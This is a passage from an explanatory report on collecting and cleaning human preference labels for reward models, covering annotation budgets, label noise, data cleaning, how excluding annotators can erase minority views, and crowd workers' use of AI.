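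Their examples include photographs that someone has to go out and take. For preference comparisons, a language model writes the responses cheaply, though a prompt from a doctor or lawyer can be expensive. At 60 cents a label and 80% accuracy, the rough rule favours three labels per item once a new prompt and its responses cost more than about $1. At 95% accuracy, the threshold is about $5.40.

Sheng and colleagues also show that extra votes help most when annotators are moderately accurate. Three people who are each right 70% of the time are right 78% of the time by majority vote. With annotators who are right 90% of the time, going from three votes to 11 adds little. The amount of data matters too, because a model that has stopped improving with more items may still improve with better labels.

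A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator. If three annotators are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time, and a developer who can identify the best one should use that person alone. If their accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90%, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, and a gain of 0.2 percentage points over the best annotator hardly justifies tripling the cost.

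Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, argue that models often do better with one noisy label per item. They say that the annotators' accuracy, the budget and the model's expressiveness can make relabelling worthwhile. An expressive model can fit complicated patterns, so it can probably memorize individual mistakes more easily.

Khetan and colleagues proved that one label per item is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time, assuming two possible answers, equally good annotators and a large enough budget. The proof applies to their own training method, which doesn't need repeated labels to judge annotators. The method trains a model on all the labels, estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with the model, and then trains again with the labels weighted accordingly.

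In experiments, single labels worked best even with much worse annotators. In one simulation, workers classified images into ten categories; a fifth of them were always right and the others chose at random. Single labels gave the best results with the new method, whereas the older Dawid–Skene approach improved as labels per item rose from one to five. Single labels also gave the best results on 35,000 real annotations of objects in photographs.

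Unlike Dawid–Skene, the new method could in principle be used on the invented batch. But 1,000 comparisons are probably too few to train a good enough model, and 50 labels per person are few for estimating each annotator's accuracy. Like other reliability estimates, these accuracy estimates would also be lower for annotators whose tastes differ from the majority's.

### Relabelling only the suspicious items

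In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared three ways to spend a budget of 12,000 annotations on language tasks. They simulated the annotation by drawing from datasets with several human labels per item. The first plan was to label 12,000 items once, and the second was to label 4,000 items three times. The third was a compromise in which they labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model on them, and added two more labels for each of the 1,000 items whose recorded label was least likely under the model.

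The table shows average scores across the trained models. The last column uses the best available label for each of 12,000 items, regardless of the budget.

| Task | 4,000 items, three labels each | 12,000 items, one label each | 10,000 items, 1,000 relabelled | 12,000 items, best labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 80.4 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 56.9 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
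| Sentiment | 59.8 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 26.9 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Labelling everything three times was the worst plan for every task and every model. Relabelling the suspicious items scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than labelling everything once, but these gains are about the size of the variation between training runs, or smaller. The clearest evidence that the selection helped is that relabelling 1,000 random items instead lowered one model's score on all four tasks. On the sentiment task, 57% of the items selected for relabelling had wrong labels, and deleting the suspicious items gave worse results than relabelling them.

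Even perfect labels would have improved the single-label plan by at most 1.5 points. On tasks like these, a developer with a fixed budget is unlikely to gain much from any way of redistributing labels.

In *Re-Active Learning* (2016), Lin, Mausam and Weld considered whether to relabel an old item or label a new one at each step. Retraining the model each time to make that choice is impractical for large models. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 30 years for 12,000 annotations, so they trained once and relabelled the suspicious items together.

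### Random and systematic errors in training

These experiments mostly treat errors as random, but people tend to make similar mistakes on similar items. Chong and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on a task in which a model labels words in tweets as nouns, verbs and so on. They replaced up to 20% of the correct labels, either at random or with real annotators' wrong answers. The model's accuracy, measured against correct test labels, stayed high with random errors but fell steadily with human ones.

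When the test labels contained the same human errors, the model's measured accuracy seemed to rise as its true accuracy fell. Meta's test of its reward models has a similar weakness because it used comparisons from the same annotators.

Wu studied errors in preference comparisons by randomly swapping some of the preferred and rejected responses in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, then training reward models on it. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the models' accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank faster. It halved at 16.3% swapped labels in a model with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% in one with two billion.

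Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. The standard preference formula puts the responses' scores 2.2 points apart. Randomly swapping 20% of the labels reduces A's share of recorded wins to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. Wu treats this smaller gap as a loss of half the reward signal. That probably overstates the damage, because the reward model still ranks A first and its lower confidence is justified.

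A better test is whether the reward model picks good responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let the reward models choose among them, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit over random choice shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared when half were swapped. But the corrupted models' own scores for their choices kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would think the selection was working. The original labels also contained errors, so the test measures only the harm from the additional swaps.

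*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. Accuracy on a standard reward model test was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% after the researchers randomized a quarter of them, and 75.7% after they randomized half. A random label is sometimes right by luck, so randomizing half the labels does roughly as much damage as swapping a quarter. Systematic shifts in the ratings hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones, and they do the most harm when they change which response wins.

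Wu's most worrying result came from swapping 30% of the labels, chosen by how close the pairs were. Swapping labels on the pairs with the clearest winners left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Real annotators find close pairs hardest, so their errors probably concentrate there. But an annotator who can't tell two responses apart will guess and get about half of such pairs right, whereas Wu reversed every targeted label. The swaps therefore resemble a shared bias on close pairs, such as always preferring the longer response, more than ordinary uncertainty.

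Recent methods for handling errors in preference data try to account for this unevenness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and *CleanRM* (2026) combines a large set of doubtful labels with a few trusted ones. Trusted labels are useful because they come from outside the process that produced the errors. A developer who has already paid for an audit could use the reviewer's verdicts on the sample as trusted labels.

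### Does cleaning preference data help?

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to match the treatment of labelling errors to their causes. It compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset with the choices of eight reward models. All eight models' choices differed from the label in 7% of cases, and five to seven models' choices differed in another 19%.

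Three readers then re-examined 160 of the comparisons, with the option of calling both responses good or both bad. Where all eight models and most of the readers disagreed with the original label, 64% of the labels were clear mistakes. Other problems came from the comparisons themselves rather than from carelessness. Some prompts asked about matters of taste, such as where to travel, and some pairs contained two harmful answers, so neither label would have been right.

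Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the labels that all eight models opposed, deleted many of the disputed comparisons about harmful requests, and kept those that seemed to reflect differences in taste. A language model trained on the revised data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. The 77 includes ties, so two equally good models could both score well above 50%.

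By 2026, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* had estimated the noise in the same dataset at 39%. That is higher than the 26% of labels that most of the eight reward models contradicted, which shows how much such estimates depend on the method. Neither figure measures the share of labels that a careful reviewer would call wrong.

A larger test had less encouraging results. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied 13 automatic cleaning methods to four preference datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each version and scored its answers with a separate reward model. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the model trained on the cleaned data scored lower than the one trained on the original data.

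Only one method improved the scores on all four datasets. It removed every comparison in which a majority of six reward models contradicted the label. The table shows the results of removing these comparisons and of reversing their labels instead. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove opposed labels | Reverse opposed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
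| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Across all the methods with both versions, removing labels beat reversing them in 16 of 20 cases. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the opposed comparisons in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Reversing a label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the reversed labels had been correct. Having people redo the labels runs into the same problem, since a new annotator given the same two bad responses still has to pick one. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators mark both responses as bad so that the developer can remove the item.

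Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but their figures support this only weakly. They tested shares from 10% to 40% for two methods on four datasets, and 10% had the best average score of these shares in four of the eight cases. For one method, every share they tried on UltraFeedback gave worse results than removing nothing. The right share seems to depend on the dataset, so a developer would have to test several.

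The evaluation also favours cleaning by reward models to some extent, because reward models chose which labels to remove and another reward model scored the results. If these models share biases, cleaning will raise the scores whether or not people prefer the answers. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's judgments against human ones on 50 examples and report good agreement, but a larger human evaluation would be more convincing. None of the 13 methods removed comparisons at random, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a smaller random subset of the data would have done.

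### Correcting labels by hand

The strongest recent evidence for correcting labels comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied training in which a program rewards the model when its answer matches a reference answer. The models turned questions into database queries, and people had written the reference queries.

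One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 items, another checked the corrections, and a third settled any disagreement. They changed 372 items and deleted none. Five models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original items than when trained on the corrected ones. The questions and the number of items stayed the same, so the corrections most likely explain the difference.

Zhu and Kang also tested whether better algorithms could make up for wrong reference answers in mathematics. With half the answers wrong, none of five improved training methods did consistently better than the standard one, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than standard training on clean data. One of the five was designed for noisy rewards, and the researchers gave it the true error rate. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy fell by about 1.5%, and they found no safe level of error.

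Earlier studies had reported that this kind of training worked almost as well even when all the answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had rejected correct answers because they were in a different format. Experiments that use wrong labels on purpose therefore need to check that those labels are wrong.

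These results may not carry over to preference comparisons. Most of the database items were wrong, far more than in the invented batch, and the corrections had a clear standard to meet. A program that rewards a wrong query also reinforces the same mistake each time that item comes up, whereas random errors in comparisons partly cancel out across similar items. The experiment supports paying for corrections to items that have a right answer, such as a factual claim or a safe dose.

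### When annotators disagree, delete the item?

*Omni-Reward* deleted rejected items when building a test for reward models that covers text, images, video and sound. Annotators wrote criteria for judging each pair of responses, and three PhD students then compared the responses under those criteria. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then removed the 15% with conflicting preferences, which left 3,725 items. The two steps removed 38% of the items if both figures are shares of the original total, or about 35% if the 15% applies only to what was left after the first step.

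Deleting an item with an invalid criterion loses only the work that went into it, because the item can't test anything. But when preferences conflict, the item may be clear and the responses just close in quality, so deleting it can discard a valid comparison. The team had already let annotators record ties, but annotators have to agree on a tie too.

Deleting items with conflicting judgments is easier to defend for a test set than for training data, because each remaining item has an answer that a model can match, and wrong answers in a test make good models look worse. But the deleted items are probably among the hardest, so a reward model's accuracy on the other 3,725 is likely to be higher than on a random sample of the original pairs. *Omni-Reward* could have kept the conflicting items as a separate set, with all three judgments attached. That set could test whether a reward model gives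 the two responses in each pair similar scores, which the cleaned test can't measure.

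## Whose judgments are lost when annotators are excluded

*Omni-Reward* deleted items on which its annotators disagreed. Developers more often remove the annotators, and if they score people by how often they agree with others, they can remove everyone who holds a minority view.

Suppose 100 annotators answer questions on which there are two reasonable views. Eighty hold view A and 20 hold view B. All are fairly careful and record their own view 90% of the time. The share of answers supporting A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The developer excludes anyone who agrees with the majority answer on fewer than 60% of items. The annotators who hold A agree with it about 90% of the time and stay, but those who hold B agree with it only by mistake, about 10% of the time, so all 20 are excluded. Measured support for A rises to 90%.

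True support is 80%, so the data were six points too low before the exclusions and are ten points too high afterwards. Yet the data's quality would appear to have improved, because the chance that two annotators give the same answer rises from about 61% to 82%.

A self-consistency rule treats both groups alike. An annotator whose answers match their own view 90% of the time repeats an answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whichever view they hold. Someone who clicks at random repeats an answer half the time and fails the check. Under the majority rule, the random clicker agrees with the majority on 50% of items and scores far higher than a careful annotator who holds B.

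The developer can also use the 82% to correct the result without excluding anyone. It implies a slip rate of 10%, so the true figure is (0.74 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8, or 80%. This works only if slips are random and about equally common in both groups.

In practice, two groups rarely differ on every item. If they differ on a quarter of the items, a careful person who holds B agrees with the majority 70% of the time and should pass. But if the developer checks only 20 items per person, 11% of the people who hold B will fall below 60% by chance, while almost nobody who holds A will. This partial loss is much harder to notice than the disappearance of a whole group.

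### Filtering out inconsistent people

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded preferences aren't preferences at all, because people who are asked for an opinion tend to give one even if they have none. They examined two datasets in which each person judged many items. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Most of these prompts were borderline cases, chosen because people were likely to disagree about them.

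Some of the answers do look like noise. One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The overall rate of inconsistency is harder to establish. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs in PRISM in which someone's scores for two very similar prompts differed by at least 15 points, and they counted each pair as an inconsistency. But only 65 of the pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt. In the others, the annotator was scoring two different responses, which may have deserved different scores.

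To test the effect of filtering, they used the harm ratings and another measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same number of that person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. When the researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average.

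They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller figures. The 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the inconsistent half moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

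To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Drawing only from the consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Dropping a random half of the annotators would also have changed some verdicts, because so many prompts were close calls, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

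The filter removed half of the annotators, who were more lenient on average. It is less clear how much noise it removed, because two kinds of annotator have a high ratio. Someone who moves the slider at random has a ratio near 1, but so does someone who judges each prompt on its details and ignores the theme. Suppose one prompt asks how pharmacies store opioids and another asks how to steal them. A careful annotator might rate them 5 and 90, which would raise the ratio, while someone who gives every prompt about drugs an 80 would look consistent.

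The inconsistent half may also be lenient because they really are more tolerant, or because some of them are answering at random, which gives an average of about 50 and lowers the group's mean wherever careful people's ratings are higher. Most likely the filter removed some noise and some real opinions. Having everyone rate some of the prompts again would help to separate noise from opinion, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice.

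Age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. A developer comparing the sample's demographics before and after this filter would therefore see little change, even though the average judgment had become stricter. Demographics are also a weak guide to opinions about harm. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, but personal traits, including psychological ones, explained only about 2% of the variation.

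### Disagreement as information

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that the idea of one correct answer for every item is a myth, and that disagreement between annotators can carry information. To study such disagreement, Aroyo later led a project, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the US judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In those conversations, other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful.

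Safety experts at Google also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. If a developer used the expert labels as gold questions, an annotator who always agreed with the crowd's majority would score 66% and fail most of the entry tests that feedback projects use.

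PRISM gives some idea of how excluding annotators could hurt users. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a sample of people choose one language model for everyone, then measured how well that model suited different groups. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. A model chosen by 100 white Americans suited the US population slightly better on average than one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white people worse. A developer who tracks only average satisfaction could therefore narrow the pool of annotators, see the average improve and not notice that a minority is worse off.

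However, careless answers can look like real disagreement. Suppose all 100 annotators in the opening example hold view A, but 40 of them click at random and the other 60 choose A 90% of the time. Support for A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, the same as before. A developer who protected the other 26% as a minority view would be protecting an opinion that none of the annotators hold. The majority rule would work well here, since most of the people it removed would be random clickers.

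The two cases look identical in the totals but differ in each annotator's record. Twenty people who each agree with the majority 10% of the time hold a different view, while 40 who each agree half the time may be guessing. Telling these groups apart requires many items per person and several labels per item, which few preference datasets have. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 labels per conversation and still say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from annotators' mistakes, badly designed tasks and poor items.

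PRISM and DICES handled this problem differently. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues required fluent English but gave no guidelines on what makes a good response, and they kept conversations with offensive content. They warned people that they wouldn't pay for text written by a language model, then read 100 randomly chosen texts and found none that seemed to come from one. This protected unusual opinions but also let in the three scores for "Hello". For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 annotators for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

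### Who fails the checks

In *Reputation as a sufficient condition for data quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, which reports experiments on approval rates, Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) warned that excluding people who fail attention checks could bias a sample. DICES provides a small test of this concern because its researchers counted the people in each group before and after the exclusions.

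| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latino | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

Men were almost three times as likely as women to be removed. If the rules affected men and women equally, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. This suggests a real difference, but the sample was divided in three different ways, so one such gap could still be due to chance. The exclusions reduced the share of men from 50% to 45%, a fairly small change that matters more if the men who were removed would have judged the conversations differently from those who stayed.

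The fewer people are excluded, the less their exclusion can change the makeup of a sample. In *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how people judge congresswomen, 3,601 of 3,845 participants passed the attention check, so excluding the rest removes 6.3%. Even if everyone excluded came from a group that made up half of the sample, that group's share would fall only to 46.6%. With the 15% that DICES removed, it could fall to 41%.

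Checks that require annotators to come back later also exclude the many who don't return. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that for important datasets, developers should ask annotators to judge some items again after a week or two. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to PRISM, included 530 of the original 1,500 participants. Its sample contained 49% of the original participants aged 55 to 64 but only 27% of those aged 18 to 24. The ethnic mix hardly changed. If a developer kept only people who had passed a second session, it would lose a larger share of younger annotators, even if they were equally consistent. Repeating items within one session avoids this loss, though people may remember their first answers.

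Rules about conduct can also accidentally flag annotators for their opinions. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how harmful they found AI-generated images. Each person saw about 50 images, plus five harmless ones as attention checks. Someone who clicked "not harmful" every time would pass all five checks, so the researchers also flagged anyone who gave that answer more than 35 times.

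But an annotator can sincerely give that many "not harmful" answers. Five trained safety raters had already judged each of the 1,000 images, and for 759 of them, at most two of the five raters had chosen "unsafe". An annotator who agreed with the trained raters' majority would therefore mark about 38 of 50 images as harmless and get flagged. The rule probably also flags men and white people more often, since they gave lower harm ratings on average than women and Black people. Including a few images that almost anyone would call harmful would catch the same careless clicking without counting how many images an annotator considers harmless.

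In this project, a reviewer read each flagged annotator's answers and looked for reasonable explanations before deciding whether to exclude that person. Annotators who had missed an attention check could stay if their comments were thoughtful. This review makes the exclusion rule much safer, as long as the reviewer doesn't mistake an annotator's leniency for carelessness.

### Items that disappear

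A dataset can also lose coverage when developers keep every annotator but discard the items annotators disagree on. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots apply or ignore a user's stored preferences as the situation requires. A user may like jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter to a court. Three annotators decided whether each preference suited each situation, and the researchers kept only the unanimous cases.

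The annotators were unanimous on 94.3% of the candidate preferences, so requiring unanimity removed only 5.7%. The researchers had already made a larger cut, from 49 situations to 39, by leaving out those where the right answer might depend on culture or personal relationships, such as a message to a former partner about shared responsibilities. These cuts make sense for a test that needs clear answers, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not cover informal or delicate communication. A developer therefore can't assume that a chatbot with a good score will handle the message to the former partner well.

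The three annotators may also have agreed so often because they all helped write the paper. They differed in age and cultural background and worked independently, but presumably shared an idea of what the test was for. Three strangers might have agreed less often, and the same rule would then have removed more.

Requiring annotators to be unanimous removes more minority judgments than one might expect. Suppose 80% of people think a preference suits a situation and 20% don't, and three random people judge each of many such items. They will be unanimous on 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, of the items, so the rule discards nearly half. Only 1.5% of the remaining items will carry the minority's answer, compared with 20% of the labels collected, even if nobody intended to exclude the minority.

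The rule also keeps some items that it should remove. If people are evenly split on an item, three annotators will still agree by chance a quarter of the time, and the dataset will record their agreement as consensus. Adding more annotators makes this less likely, but it also removes more of the items on which nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of the population agrees on an item, ten annotators will be unanimous only about 60% of the time.

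Views can disappear even earlier, when a language model writes the responses that annotators will compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested how often a set of four responses included at least one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. Only 15% of sets did when models wrote the four responses independently. Someone who wanted a religious answer to a message about grief would usually have had to choose among secular ones. This loss occurs whichever annotators are excluded. Asking one model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

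### Ways to limit the loss

The most direct remedy is to exclude annotators for their conduct, such as failing to read, pasting the same text or contradicting themselves on repeated items, rather than for their opinions. In the opening example, a self-consistency rule removes random clickers and keeps both groups, though it would also keep anyone who is consistently careless. Conduct rules can also affect groups unevenly, as the removal of men from DICES may show. A developer should therefore count how many people are removed from each group, even when the rule concerns only conduct.

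If a rule removes more people from one group, the developer can recruit replacements from the same group. Rastogi and colleagues instead recruited extra people in advance. They defined 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity and recruited 23 to 25 people for each, although they needed only about 20. After exclusions, they had 637 people, or 21 per group on average.

Large surveys suggest that quotas work when recruiters can observe a trait and reach the people who have it. *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022), a survey in 12 countries, removed people who answered too fast, clicked in patterns or failed an attention check. It still matched its age and gender targets to within 4% in every country, but it missed its education targets in six, including India and Mexico, because people with little schooling were hard to reach online.

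Replacing excluded annotators helps less when a minority view isn't tied to demographics. Suppose view B is equally common among men and women, young and old, and the majority rule has removed the 20 people who hold it. Twenty replacements from the same demographic groups will include about 16 people who hold A and four who hold B. Measured support for A falls only from 90% to 87%. If the developer applies the majority rule to the replacements as well, it returns to 90%, even though the sample has the right demographics throughout.

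A developer can also give more weight to the remaining members of a group that has shrunk. This loses little precision when the imbalance is small. DICES ended up with 57 women and 47 men, and weighting the two groups equally would make the 104 people about as informative as 103 equally weighted ones. The loss is much larger when few members of a group remain. If only two of the 20 people who hold B remained, each would have to count ten times, and the 82 remaining annotators would give about as precise an estimate as 36 equally weighted ones. Those two would also probably be the ones who agree most with A, because that is how they passed the rule. If nobody who holds B remains, weighting cannot recover that group's judgments.

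Keeping minority views in the dataset doesn't ensure that the trained model reflects them. As with randomly swapped labels, raising A's support from 74% to 90% mainly makes the reward model more confident. A language model trained to maximize the score will favour A whether or not the developer excluded the minority. Exclusions are more likely to change the winner when opinion is nearly even, as it was for many prompts in PluriHarms.

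A developer has to model annotators separately to serve both groups. Aroyo and colleagues describe a method by Davani and colleagues that trains one shared network but predicts each annotator's label individually. This method improved hate speech detection. Li and colleagues likewise found that adapting AI safety models to individual annotators improved the models' predictions of harm ratings, though much room for improvement remained.

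Such models need a lot of data from each person. Everyone in PluriHarms rated 150 prompts, whereas each annotator in the invented batch labelled 50 comparisons that nobody else saw. The models also can't separate opinions from habits, such as always picking the longer response. And when two groups want incompatible answers, the developer still has to choose one or let users choose. PRISM suggests that letting users choose has some value, because no model was the favourite of US participants more than 45% of the time, even with only four to choose from.

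The easiest remedy is to publish results with and without the exclusions. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* registered three versions of its sample: one that excludes nobody for inattention (keeping 100% of participants), one that excludes people who failed the attention check (93.7%), and one that also requires passing an audio check on the first attempt (93.5%). Registering the versions in advance also stops researchers from picking whichever one gives the result they like.

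Rastogi and colleagues left flagged annotators out of their main results but kept them in the dataset, so other researchers can apply a different rule. A developer that can't release individual labels could still publish the figures from before and after exclusion. In the opening example, a reader who saw both 74% and 90% would know that excluding annotators had changed the result by 16 percentage points, and could ask who the 20 excluded people were.

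## Reports from contractors and leaked reviewing instructions

Developers rarely reveal which annotators they have excluded or why. For the largest companies, most public information about these decisions comes from journalists, leaked documents and annotators. Many annotators speak only anonymously because they fear losing their work. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), reports that non-disclosure agreements routinely keep data workers from reporting harms or seeking redress. People with a complaint also have more reason to contact a reporter, so their accounts can establish that a practice occurs but not how common it is.

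### Rating real ChatGPT conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Cox, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, saw instruction guides, prompts and the rating system. An annotator picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of that user's past requests to ChatGPT. The annotator then writes down what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of responses.

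The written summary lets a reviewer check whether the annotator understood the request, which a comparison recorded only as "A" or "B" doesn't show. If a user wants a cover letter shortened and the annotator's summary mentions writing a new one, the reviewer knows that the annotator misread the request.

One guide asks for responses that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", but careful annotators can disagree about how much warmth is appropriate. Annotators must also escalate conversations that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. If those conversations never return to the ordinary ratings, the dataset will contain fewer of the most personal ones. OpenAI told Cox that a filter removes personal details before contractors see the prompts, but acknowledged that some get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

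Some OpenAI projects are much larger, with more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Other contractors review their work. If 10,000 people each rated 20 items a day, reading 1% of the items at three minutes each would take 100 hours a day.

### How much feedback AI writes

The same article reports that several contractors lost their jobs for having AI do their work. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. That is one person's impression, and "tons" could mean 1% or 20% of the group.

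An early measurement of AI use by crowd workers appeared in June 2023 in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish older human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it was 99% accurate on test examples. Of 46 new summaries, the classifier marked 21 (46%) as AI-written at the usual cut-off and 15 (33%) when the researchers required near certainty. The sample was small, and the confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so rates may have been lower for other kinds of work.

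Later estimates vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports suspected rates of AI use of 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, but the researchers could not confirm individual cases. When they asked participants directly, 39% of the Mechanical Turk group and none of the Prolific group admitted using AI. Yet in another 2025 study, 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. The two research teams may have asked about different things, such as use in one survey or use in general, but self-reports can't establish how common AI use is.

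Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting AI. These figures count researchers who saw at least one case, so they don't show what share of answers AI wrote. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey.

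All of these estimates concern written text, not preference comparisons. Comparisons leave less work to hand over to a chatbot, since choosing A or B takes one click. But reading two long responses first can take several minutes, and an annotator in a hurry could ask a chatbot which is better.

### Why the usual checks work less well

An annotator's track record is tied to an account. If a chatbot did part of the earlier work, a good record reflects how well the person and the chatbot did together, and is only weak evidence of the person's own judgment.

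The labelling company Scale AI requires biometric verification on Outlier, its platform for annotators. This can help show that the account holder is at the keyboard, but not who wrote the answer. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb announced five complaints arguing that Outlier's verification and tracking break European data protection law (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*.

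Gold questions are good at catching annotators who answer without reading, but they are less suited to catching those who use a chatbot, because its answers are based on the text of the question. Gold questions also need clear answers, which a model is most likely to get right. Choosing them by a reward model's certainty makes this worse, because it selects the comparisons that are easiest for models. Researchers have also found that fully automated respondents can pass standard survey checks.

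Multiple-choice comprehension questions still have some use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, only 67% of the suspected AI users answered one correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. All the chatbots the researchers tested got it right. The researchers suspect that some people used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

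Written justifications have probably lost more of their value, because they used to take some effort and a chatbot can now explain either choice fluently in seconds. Two raters in the same study found the suspected AI answers more polished and detailed than the others. An auditor who rewards polish and detail may therefore favour annotators who use AI over those who write a plain sentence of their own.

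Agreement between annotators can also be misleading. Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of comparisons if both use the same chatbot, and on 70% otherwise. If 30% of annotators use the chatbot, those who do will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 78% of the time, compared with 70% for those who don't. A developer who excluded the annotators with the lowest agreement would mostly remove people who had done their own work.

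AI use can also narrow the views in a dataset even if every answer is sensible. In the survey, which asked how drone operators should handle people's data, 30% of respondents whose answers appeared human asked for deletion, compared with 11% of those suspected of using AI. The suspected AI answers were also more similar to one another. The suspected AI users may have differed from the other respondents in other ways, but including their answers would have lowered a developer's estimate of how many people care about deletion.

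### Deciding who used AI

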